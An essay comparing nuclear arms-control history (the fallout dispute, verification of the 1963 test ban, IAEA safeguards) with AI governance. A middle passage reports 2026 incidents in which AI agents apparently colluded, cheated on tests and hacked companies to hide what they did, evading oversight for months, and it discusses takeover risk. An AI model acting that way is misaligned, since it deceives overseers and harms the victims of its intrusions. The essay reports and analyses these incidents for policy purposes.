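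Better evidence on radiation would not have ended this argument. Teller feared that a test ban would leave the West exposed to Soviet aggression, so he could have accepted Pauling's numbers and still wanted to continue testing. Pauling thought a ban was the first step towards preventing nuclear war. They were still arguing about the science in 1962, when Teller claimed in a magazine that fallout might be slightly beneficial. Pauling called this contrary to fact in *Comments on the article "The Fallout Scare"*.

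### Committees that could not settle it

Governments had meanwhile asked scientists for authoritative answers. The National Academy of Sciences (1956), in a draft press release for its report that June, warned that any radiation reaching the reproductive cells could cause harmful mutations. It recommended that the average person receive no more than 10 roentgens from artificial sources before the age of 30. Medical and dental X-rays already accounted for about 3 of those roentgens, but fallout for only perhaps a tenth of one, so the Academy also concluded that the tests had not raised radiation to dangerous levels and would not if they continued at the current rate.

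Britain's Medical Research Council published its own report the same month. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi writes in *Political Fallout* that the British and American committees were similarly reassuring about genetic damage but disagreed strongly over strontium-90 and cancer. Campaigners in both countries used the disagreement to demand that their governments suspend tests as a precaution.

In December 1955 the UN General Assembly created the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, with scientists from 15 countries, including both superpowers. The United States and Britain sponsored it as a purely technical body because they wanted to keep fallout separate from a test ban. They supplied much of the research and expected a reassuring answer. Japanese and Soviet scientists challenged them, helped by the discovery of badly contaminated rice in Japan.

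The committee did not have to decide who was right about small doses. One of its working papers, published by the United Nations, calculated the effects of fallout both with and without a threshold below which radiation does no harm. The members unanimously adopted their first report in June 1958, and a second followed in 1962. Governments that distrusted each other's scientists now had a common set of measurements, and could see how much of their disagreement came from unproven assumptions about the threshold.

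### How states agreed on a ban anyway

The IAEA has credited the committee's two reports with laying the scientific grounds for the 1963 test ban. They probably helped, mainly by making it hard for any government to insist that fallout was harmless. But neither the reports nor years of public protest ended testing at first. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused their tests in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. In 1961 and 1962 the two superpowers set off 264 megatons, by von Hippel's figures, or about 60 percent of the total from all atmospheric tests in history.

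Public pressure made atmospheric tests more damaging politically. During the pause in testing, scientists and residents in places such as Minnesota and Wales checked their own food and found unusually high contamination in wheat and milk. Officials had to admit that their assurances of safety had a weak scientific basis. Higuchi argues that some leaders and their advisers also came to see fallout as morally objectionable, even though they still treated testing as a matter of national security.

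Underground testing made it much easier to act on those objections. American opponents of arms control had developed it to contain fallout without giving up tests, and Soviet scientists later developed it too. When talks on a complete ban stalled over the number of on-site inspections, Sakharov urged his government to accept a ban on tests everywhere except underground, and this time it listened. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had also frightened leaders on both sides.

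The resulting treaty's preamble mentions ending radioactive contamination, but the treaty contains no estimate of deaths and no safe dose. Governments only had to agree to stop atmospheric explosions, and they could do so for different reasons. Someone who agreed with Pauling could support the ban to save lives, while someone who agreed with Teller could accept it because tests could still continue underground. France and China considered atmospheric tests too useful to give up and did not sign. France continued them until 1974 and China until 1980.

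Scientists have still not fully settled how harmful small doses of radiation are. As a precaution, most regulators assume that harm is proportional to the dose. *Nuclear Power Reforms* reports that President Trump's executive orders on nuclear power have revived the debate.

### The objection from Hiroshima

Critics of the comparison can reply that fallout was a side issue. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the use of atomic weapons in the Second World War made their danger obvious, while experts still disagree about whether, when and how AI might threaten global security. Pauling and Teller argued about radiation doses, but neither doubted that a nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people.

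Röhrlich doubts that shock alone turned leaders against proliferation and describes Eisenhower's motives as mixed. When Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, he wanted to limit the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear technology respectable, draw attention away from the bomb and secure American leadership of the new order.

Röhrlich is right that a demonstrated danger was not enough to bring about nuclear governance, but she does not show that states would have agreed to it without one. Every nuclear agreement came after Hiroshima had demonstrated the danger. Even the campaign against fallout gained wide support only after Castle Bravo had produced visible victims. The nuclear record supports only the claim that states which already feared a technology could agree to restrict one use of it while experts disputed how much harm that use did.

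### Which dispute AI resembles

The most serious warnings about AI concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. Nobody has built it, so the argument resembles the one over whether an atomic bomb was possible. Researchers' estimates of the danger vary widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent, but more than a third put it at 10 percent or higher. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Rabi told Fermi that a 10 percent chance is not remote if it means we may die of it, and that applies to Hubinger's figure as well.

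The physicists of 1939, however, could count neutrons in a laboratory. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes a related comparison in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists worried that it might set the atmosphere on fire, but their calculations showed that this was extraordinarily unlikely. AI researchers have no such calculation, and Browne argues that there is no technical means in sight of controlling systems more intelligent than people. He and more than 800 other public figures have called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that developers can build it safely. This would put the burden of proof on developers, whereas Teller wanted his critics to prove harm before governments stopped the tests.

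The incidents of 2026 have made part of the AI dispute more like the one over fallout, because experts now have real events to interpret. The BBC journalist Joe Tidy (2026), in *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over*, describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, found ways to communicate, cheated on tests and hacked several companies to try to hide what they were doing. Ajeya Cotra, who helped write an independent report on the incident, read tens of thousands of the agents' messages and reasoning records and felt that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the agents had gone against the spirit of what the company taught them, but OpenAI is still building more capable ones.

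Cotra is extrapolating from a harm that people survived to one that nobody has seen, much as Sakharov extrapolated from high doses to low ones. But Sakharov had a measured dose and a disputed but definite rule for converting it into cases. Nobody has an agreed unit for how close an AI system is to taking over, or a rule for converting a number of break-ins into a probability of catastrophe. Predictions about AI also vary much more widely, from no catastrophe to extinction, whereas estimates of how many people fallout would harm ranged from none to millions over thousands of years.

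Blackett's argument also has a counterpart in Horowitz and Kahn's view that slightly better AI is only slightly more useful to a state. But that dispute is about military advantage, and resolving it would not show whether developers can control their systems.

On the whole, the dispute over superintelligence most resembles the one between Szilard and Fermi, while the dispute over misbehaving agents is more like the one over fallout. Nuclear history therefore supports rules about AI incidents and testing much more strongly than it supports a ban on something many experts doubt anyone can build.

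### The four questions applied to expert disagreement

Experts disagreed about fallout for years, at least as publicly as they now disagree about AI. But their dispute was narrower, because they shared most of the measurements and all regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, while experts on AI have no such common ground.

Governments signed a treaty that did not depend on settling the scientific disagreement. Shared measurements and public pressure helped, but the main reason they could sign was that underground testing let them stop spreading fallout without giving up new weapons.

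Some of these means could be available for AI. An international committee of scientists could collect evidence on incidents and work out what follows from each side's assumptions, as the UN committee did for radiation. The committee would need companies to disclose incidents promptly, which is not safe to assume. According to Tidy, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were out of control for months before anyone noticed. The public could also demand action, especially after an accident with identifiable victims.

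AI has no obvious equivalent of underground testing for its most serious risk. Governments could require developers to test dangerous systems on isolated computers and still let them develop new models, which would resemble the 1963 bargain. That might prevent more break-ins like those of 2026. But if Browne is right that nobody could control a superintelligent system, developing one in a sealed laboratory would not make it safe, and states would have to give up something they want.

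## Why the 1963 test ban left out underground tests

Many of the specialists who doubt that states could govern AI point to how hard it would be for outsiders to check what a country or company was doing. The nuclear powers had the same difficulty with test bans. They could recognise an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but a tremor from underground might be a bomb or an earthquake. Between 1958 and 1963 they failed to agree on how often foreign inspectors could investigate, so they signed a treaty that left out underground tests and required no inspectors.

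### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An explosion in the atmosphere throws out radioactive debris, which the wind carries across borders, where other countries can collect it. It also produces sound and radio waves that distant instruments can detect. Sound from an explosion in the ocean travels a long way through the water. Western and Soviet scientists agreed on most of this when they met in 1958, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical side of the negotiations.

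A bomb buried deep enough leaves its debris in the rock. The United States first managed this on 19 September 1957 with Rainier, a test in Nevada with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, or 1,700 tons of TNT. Only the tremor from such a test travels far, and about ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce tremors of similar size. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* told the US National Security Council that the existing American system was almost certain to detect an underground explosion of 10 kilotons or more, but could not identify it as nuclear.

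In 1958 scientists thought they had one way to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, which was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake two masses of rock slip past each other, so the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. A clear downward first movement at any station would therefore rule out a bomb.

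This method required a clear signal and trustworthy station staff. Small tremors often emerge so gradually from the background noise that nobody can tell which way the ground moved first. Western scientists pointed out that whoever ran a station could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires, so they did not want to rely on stations staffed by the country under suspicion.

### The Geneva plan

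On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. Eisenhower called the announcement a gimmick, but according to the National Security Archive it put Washington under great political pressure. Eisenhower suggested that scientists first study how to monitor a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political question, not a scientific one, but then agreed to the study.

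The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August. Its members disagreed at first about how many control posts, or monitoring stations, a ban would need:

| Delegation | Control posts | What the posts were meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Listen for atmospheric tests, leaving underground ones to existing earthquake stations |
| American | About 650 | Identify 90% of underground events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more |
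| British | 160 to 170 on land, plus 10 ships | Identify 90% of underground events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more |

They settled on something close to the British plan, with 170 to 180 posts around the world, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. Each post on land would have about ten seismometers.

The plan still left some events unidentified. The experts estimated that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would look just like 5-kiloton explosions (quoted in *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles each time, because the instruments could not locate an event more precisely. The experts did not settle who would order an inspection. Western delegates wanted one after every unidentified event, while Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide case by case,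 with a veto for each member.

Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, welcomed the finding that supervising a test ban was "technically possible", especially because Soviet experts agreed. He offered to stop American tests for a year once negotiations began on 31 October. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union rushed to carry out as many tests as they could before then, and afterwards they stopped.

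### Too many earthquakes and a big hole

The Geneva plan relied on data from one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier. In October 1958 the United States conducted eight more in Nevada, and on 5 January 1959 its chief negotiator gave his Soviet counterpart the results. They showed that Rainier had been weaker than seismologists had thought. That meant ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes would resemble an explosion of any given yield. The Geneva network would be 90 percent reliable only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, four times the planned limit.

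Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. The Soviet delegates refused to discuss the new data, saying that the Americans had used different seismometers from those specified in Geneva.

They later made better objections. Only two of the eight explosions had produced useful seismic data, and fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded them could measure magnitude properly. The Americans had also averaged in readings taken 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where the structure of the Earth's interior weakens the waves, which made the explosions look smaller than they were. Romney's figures turned out to be badly wrong. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the number of such earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China was known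 to be about zero a year, partly because seismologists had found a better way to tell earthquakes from explosions.

Albert Latter, Teller's ally in the fallout dispute, suggested that a country could deliberately hide a test. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it, which sends out strong waves. Latter calculated that if the bomb went off in a large enough cavity, the walls would flex and spring back, and the tremor could be up to 300 times smaller, an effect called decoupling. A US government panel under Lloyd Berkner expected a reduction of only about ten times.

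Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, presented the theory to Soviet scientists in late 1959. Bethe recalled that they "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", since it implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. Soviet officials asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money working out how to evade one.

The theory was sound, but the cavity was hard to build. In 1962 American planners estimated that a cavity for a test of just 100 tons would take a year to build and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had spent more than $3.2 million and had not begun to build the cavity, even though nobody had to keep the work secret.

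### How loud is a 5-kiloton bomb?

Seismologists measure tremors by magnitude, a logarithmic scale on which one extra unit means waves ten times as large. For explosions in the hard rock of what became the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, they published this formula in 1992:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y)

Here m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. A normal 5-kiloton test has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 0.70, or about 4.97. If a cavity weakens the signal by Latter's factor of 300, the test produces the signal of a normal one with a yield of 5 ÷ 300 kilotons, or about 17 tons, and the magnitude falls to 3.12.

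Nobody has measured a reduction as large as Latter's. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 US National Academies report that put the largest on record at a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and expected only 20 to 40 in other rock. The last column below uses the formula that Romney apparently used, m = 3.9 + ⅔ log₁₀(Y), which came from Nevada.

| How the 5-kiloton bomb goes off | Apparent yield | Magnitude, Kazakhstan formula | Magnitude, Romney's formula |
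|---|---|---|---|
| Packed in rock | 5,000 tons | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| In a cavity, reduction of 20 | 250 tons | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| In a cavity, reduction of 40 | 125 tons | 3.77 | 3.30 |
| In a cavity, reduction of 70 | 71 tons | 3.59 | 3.14 |
| In a cavity, reduction of 300 | 17 tons | 3.12 | 2.71 |

The figures for muffled explosions are rough because the formulas describe normal ones, but they help to explain the deadlock. In March 1962 American and British experts agreed that their stations outside the Soviet Union could detect events of magnitude 4.75 or slightly less, and that the Geneva network would detect events down to 3.75, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962). By Romney's formula, a normal 5-kiloton test would fall below the first limit, so the Soviet Union could have conducted one undetected without digging a cavity. By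 the later formula, the outside stations would have detected that test, and the Geneva network would barely have detected a bomb muffled in hard rock.

Because of differences in geology, seismic waves from a test in Nevada are weaker when they reach distant stations than waves from an equally large test in Kazakhstan. By later measurements, a magnitude of 4.75 means about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Kazakhstan. Romney's formula gave 19 kilotons for that magnitude. American officials therefore applied pessimistic Nevada figures to the Soviet Union, where tests would be much easier to detect, which made inspections seem more necessary than they were.

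A seismic station could detect a tremor without identifying its cause. In December 1961 the United States set off a 3-kiloton device in New Mexico, and stations as far away as Japan and Sweden recorded it. But the readings put the explosion in the wrong place and at a depth of about 130 kilometres, when it was at 350 metres. Under the inspection rules the Soviet Union had proposed, the event would have passed for an earthquake and no inspector would have visited the site.

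### From 20 inspections to seven

In April 1959 Eisenhower suggested banning only tests in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres, because everyone could police those. His proposal contained most of what became the treaty four years later. Khrushchev refused because the Americans could have gone on testing underground and in space.

In February 1960 the United States offered to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75 and asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union accepted the magnitude limit but wanted a moratorium on smaller tests too, and did not propose a number of inspections. In May an American U-2 spy plane came down in the Soviet Union, and a summit in Paris collapsed. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union offered three inspections that August but withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted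 to send in "NATO spies".

By then the moratorium was over. The Soviet Union had resumed testing on 1 September 1961, with a series it had clearly been preparing for some time. The American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case it looked like test preparation. Test-ban opponents took the episode as proof that the Soviet Union could not be trusted. But the West detected the new tests at once, including one underground in October. It had missed the preparations, which seismic stations would not have revealed.

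Bargaining resumed in 1962 and came down to a few visits a year:

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 inspections a year | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| By April 1963 | 7, then about 30 spread over seven years | 2 or 3, which Khrushchev hinted he might withdraw |

Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to President John F. Kennedy on 19 December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report, describes the last American proposal, which averaged slightly more than four inspections a year. The two sides were therefore only one or two inspections a year apart.

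The United States reduced the number of inspections it asked for largely because the science improved. In 1960, American officials thought that inspecting about 30 percent of unidentified seismic events would deter cheating, and they estimated that this would require 20 visits. Better earthquake records then cut the expected number of unidentified events in the Soviet Union to between 10 and 15 a year at magnitude 4.75 or above. Inspecting 30 percent of those would take 3 to 4.5 visits a year, so by its own earlier standard the United States could have accepted something close to the Soviet offer.

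Verification became harder in 1962, when the United States stopped proposing to exempt underground tests below a certain seismic magnitude. A ban on all tests would have required it to check smaller tremors, which are far more common. But a country developing a new weapon usually needs several tests, which gives inspectors more chances to catch one. Suppose that inspectors visit a random quarter of all suspicious events and always recognise a bomb. They have a 25 percent chance of catching a single secret test, but if there are six, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.75⁶, or 82 percent. In practice the chance would be lower, because inspectors might search the right area and find nothing.

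Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Romney told Congress in March 1963 that decoupling could weaken a signal by a factor of 200, and a group of Republicans was campaigning against any deal. Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections were necessary, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. He probably could not have got a comprehensive ban through the Senate even if Khrushchev had agreed to seven inspections.

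### Spies and cheats

Both governments had reasonable fears about inspection. Soviet secrecy was a military advantage that the United States, with its newspapers and open congressional hearings, mostly lacked. Inspectors would visit the sites of tremors, which might be near something else that Moscow wanted to hide. Soviet negotiators had argued since the 1950s that inspections before a treaty would only help American spies.

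Some American planning would have confirmed Soviet suspicions. In May 1960 the secretary of state, Christian Herter, was horrified to learn of a Pentagon study that put the cost of 21 control posts in the Soviet Union at $1 billion to $5 billion. The estimate was based on the United States building large airfields there and hiring icebreakers to bring in supplies. Officials soon withdrew it. The CIA was also interested in monitoring. It later released Scoville's account of the 1958 conference, *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, whose introduction describes the experts' conclusions as "pregnant with latent purport for intelligence".

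Seismology can still arouse suspicion. According to supporters and a US senator, China has wrongfully held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground tests, on spying charges since November 2024 (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026, *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months*).

American officials, by contrast, worried that the Soviet Union was so closed a society that it could run a secret test programme unnoticed and gain a lead in weapons, whereas the American press would probably expose any cheating at home. Western governments also thought that a treaty without strict controls would set a bad precedent for later agreements, according to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats. Teller told Republican congressmen in January 1963 that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to an unpoliced moratorium.

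In 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed detecting underground tests with sealed automatic seismometers, nicknamed "black boxes", which would record tremors inside each country without foreign staff. The Soviet government liked the idea but wanted the boxes to replace inspectors, while the Americans wanted both boxes and inspectors. By the end of January 1963, the United States might have accepted seven boxes, and the Soviet Union was offering three.

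### Ten days in Moscow

In April 1963 Britain and the United States proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev accepted. Kennedy announced the visit in a speech on 10 June and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would sign a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, and for the first time he did not also ask for a halt to underground tests. Leaving those tests out would avoid the "vexing issue of inspections", as the Arms Control Association puts it.

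The proposal was close to the one Khrushchev had turned down in 1959, but the Soviet Union had since tested weapons underground and completed two huge series of atmospheric tests. The Cuban Missile Crisis had also made the US and Soviet governments more willing to compromise. The seismic data mattered much less to this decision. Seismologists had improved their methods considerably since 1959, but the treaty did not use them.

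Averell Harriman, the American envoy, had instructions to seek a complete ban but settle for a partial one. Talks began on 15 July. His delegation included a seismologist, Frank Press, and tried to arrange meetings with Soviet colleagues, but the hosts said they were all away from Moscow or otherwise unavailable. After a few days the Americans gave up on the complete ban and presented a draft that they and the British had published the previous August. The negotiators agreed on an almost identical text by 25 July. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections.

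The treaty's five short articles don't mention verification. Each government would rely on its national technical means, such as satellites and seismometers, to monitor other states from outside their borders. The rule that debris from underground tests must stay inside the testing state's borders makes violations easier to detect. It prevents a state from covering a surface explosion with earth and calling it an underground test, and other states can collect debris that crosses the border as evidence.

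Outside monitoring was imperfect even for the tests the treaty banned. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, warned that explosions in outer space or in lakes and rivers would be hard to detect. The American government accepted that risk, though it had refused a similar one underground, where cheating would have been more useful.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, supported the treaty on four conditions. The United States had to continue extensive underground testing, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and improve its monitoring. Glenn Seaborg, the head of the AEC, thought that Kennedy had conceded a great deal to win their support. Despite these conditions, Teller told senators that they would be giving away "the future safety of this country". The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80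 votes to 19.

### What the treaty changed

By the end of 1963, more than 110 countries had joined the three original signatories. France and China stayed out, but the treaty still greatly reduced fallout.

The treaty did little to slow the development of weapons. Over the next three decades, six countries conducted more than 1,500 underground tests, roughly one a week. Testing was probably easier to continue underground because the public saw less of it, and most people had been worried about fallout in their milk rather than warhead design.

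Seismologists soon found the method that negotiators had lacked. Besides the waves that pass through the Earth's interior, earthquakes and explosions produce slower waves that spread along the surface. In 1963, a team including the seismologist James Brune found that, for interior waves of a given strength, most earthquakes had surface waves at least five times as large as the biggest from any explosion. Comparing the two kinds of wave distinguished explosions from earthquakes far more reliably than the direction of the first movement did.

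Increased funding for seismology helped improve the monitoring of underground tests. Before 1960 the US government spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. The Berkner panel recommended about $18 million, which the government provided. By the late 1960s monitoring from outside the testing country had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. Richards and Zavales calculate that the network would have detected events ten times smaller.

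Verification was one obstacle to a complete ban, but both superpowers also wanted to keep developing weapons. If verification had been the only obstacle, a complete ban should have followed around 1970. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they agreed on in 1974, still allowed underground tests of up to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and far above the smallest explosion seismologists could detect. The arguments about inspection before 1963 were sincere, but they also let each government avoid finding out whether its own military would accept a complete ban.

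Even the treaty setting a 150-kiloton limit stalled in the US Senate over allegations of Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. Geology again explains part of the confusion. By the Kazakhstan formula, a test at exactly 150 kilotons has a magnitude of 6.08. Someone who applied the later Nevada formula, m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀(Y), to that magnitude would get about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had tested at three times the limit. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure a test on its own territory, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

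Inspectors had by then begun visiting missile sites. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside one factory in each country. Moscow had called this kind of access espionage in 1961, but Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race and open up Soviet society. The treaty also limited inspectors to places on an agreed list, so each side knew in advance what the other would see, whereas a test-ban inspector would have gone wherever there was a tremor.

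The missile treaty also shows that inspection does not guarantee an agreement will last. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

### A complete ban that is not in force

The United States, Russia, Britain and France have not conducted an announced nuclear test since the early-to-mid 1990s, and China stopped in 1996, when the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested between 2006 and 2017 (Hall, *30 years later*, 2026). The treaty, which bans all nuclear tests, has never entered into force because 44 named countries must ratify it first and nine have not. The United States and China signed but never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

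Most of the treaty's monitoring works even though the treaty is not yet in force. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the monitoring, says in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026) that more than 300 facilities can detect a nuclear explosion of 500 tons or more anywhere in the world, a tenth of the size that the Geneva experts hoped to identify. He counts more than 2,000 tests in the fifty years before the treaty and fewer than a dozen announced ones in the thirty years since. The treaty also allows on-site inspections to investigate smaller events, but only once it is in force.

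This gap became important in February 2026, when the US State Department accused China of conducting a secret, decoupled (muffled) test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. It put the magnitude at 2.75, which corresponds to about 5 tons of TNT by the Kazakhstan formula. If China muffled the explosion in hard rock by a factor of 20 to 40, the real yield would have been roughly 110 to 220 tons. The formula may not suit Lop Nur, so these figures are only indicative, but they show how a country could hide a militarily useful test below the 500-ton limit.

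The seismic evidence is inconclusive. Liang reports that the international network recorded two very small events, twelve seconds apart, and that Floyd said these data alone could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, found a signal that either an explosion or an earthquake could have produced, and it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. No other government had confirmed it by mid-February, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). China denied testing and cited the same monitoring network in its defence (China's Foreign Ministry, 2026). Inspectors could have gone to Lop Nur to look for radioactive traces if the treaty had been in force.

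China also accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume US tests. In October 2025, Donald Trump had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that nobody was sure whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. Russia threatened to resume testing too, according to Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

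So far the United States has announced only a chemical explosion, which it set off in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026 to improve its detection of decoupled tests, according to NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. More hopefully, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported a week later that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea that China reportedly raised first. In November Floyd warned that a single new test could set off a domino effect, the Russian news agency Sputnik reported.

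### Avoided first, partly overcome later

The nuclear powers avoided the inspection problem in 1963 by banning only the tests they could detect from outside each other's territory and leaving underground tests legal. This worked because the tests the public most feared were also the easiest to detect. The treaty is therefore good evidence that bitter rivals can reach an agreement without trusting each other or admitting inspectors, but it is not evidence that they will open their territory to foreign inspection.

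The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but this took both a Soviet leader who wanted openness and rules on exactly where inspectors could go. For underground tests, scientists have solved most of the technical problem of detecting them, but governments have not brought into force the inspections that would deal with the rest.

Those who cite the test ban as a model for AI therefore need to find a dangerous activity that outsiders can recognise without visiting the site. Training frontier models is the obvious candidate, since it relies on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure" (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

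## How inspectors gained access to civilian nuclear plants

IAEA inspectors began visiting civilian reactors while the superpowers were failing to agree on a few inspections a year for tremors that might have been nuclear tests. Most of the governments that let them in wanted foreign reactors or fuel, and the suppliers made inspection a condition of the sale.

### From a fuel bank to an inspectorate

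Eisenhower's main proposal to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953 was that the nuclear powers each give some uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would guard it and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. He told the Assembly that the plan could start without a worldwide inspection system and the suspicions that would come with one. The plan also suited the United States, which had a larger stockpile than the Soviet Union. Two days later, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

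The Soviet government at first wanted the nuclear powers to renounce the use of the bomb. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also warned the Americans in 1954 that reactors make plutonium, so spreading reactors would spread the means to make bombs. Although this was a good argument for inspection, the Soviet delegates sided with India against strict controls when twelve countries met in Washington in 1956 to negotiate the IAEA's Statute.

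Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's nuclear programme, complained that safeguards would fall on countries that needed help, while countries with their own nuclear industries escaped them. He also objected to a draft clause that gave the agency wide control over the plutonium a country's reactors produced. The final Statute lets a country keep what it needs for peaceful work, under continuing safeguards, and allows the agency to demand only the excess. India used plutonium in its 1974 test, so Bhabha's motives deserve some suspicion. But he was right that the system discriminated, and the NPT later made this permanent.

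The IAEA's uranium bank was little used. The United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but most buyers dealt directly with the Americans, as the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission preferred. This left the agency's inspectors with very little to inspect. That changed in the 1960s, when the United States began asking its customers to let the IAEA take over the inspections that Americans had been doing.

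The inspection rules also expanded to cover more types of plant. In 1961, the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board approved rules that covered only reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, and the Soviet Union and India opposed even those. The Soviet Union began supporting the rules in 1963, probably because it had come to worry more about a West German bomb than about Western inspectors. The Board then extended the rules to large reactors in 1964, reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968.

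A country could still put one reactor under safeguards and build another next door that no inspector ever saw. The NPT's comprehensive safeguards dealt with this by letting inspectors try, for the first time, to account for a whole country's nuclear material.

### How inspectors check the accounts

A government under full safeguards first sends the IAEA a list of all its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it. Inspectors compare the design with the building. The IAEA then divides the plant into accounting areas, and the operator measures what enters and leaves each one. The government normally sends these figures to the IAEA every month.

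About once a year the operator stops work and measures all the nuclear material in the area. Inspectors compare the result with the amount recorded in the books. They also count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure the radiation coming from them and send small samples to a laboratory.

Inspectors don't have to check every container. Suppose a store holds 300 containers and an operator would have to empty ten to get enough material for a bomb. Inspectors who open 75 at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the empty ones.

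Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. If the seal on a plutonium store is intact and the camera recorded nobody getting in another way, they can rely on their last measurement. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

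How often inspectors visit depends on how soon a state could turn the material into a weapon. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity (8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium) within about a month if the material is ready for weapons use, and within three months if it is still in spent fuel. For low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies gives the significant quantity as 75 kilograms of uranium-235, and the deadline is a year.

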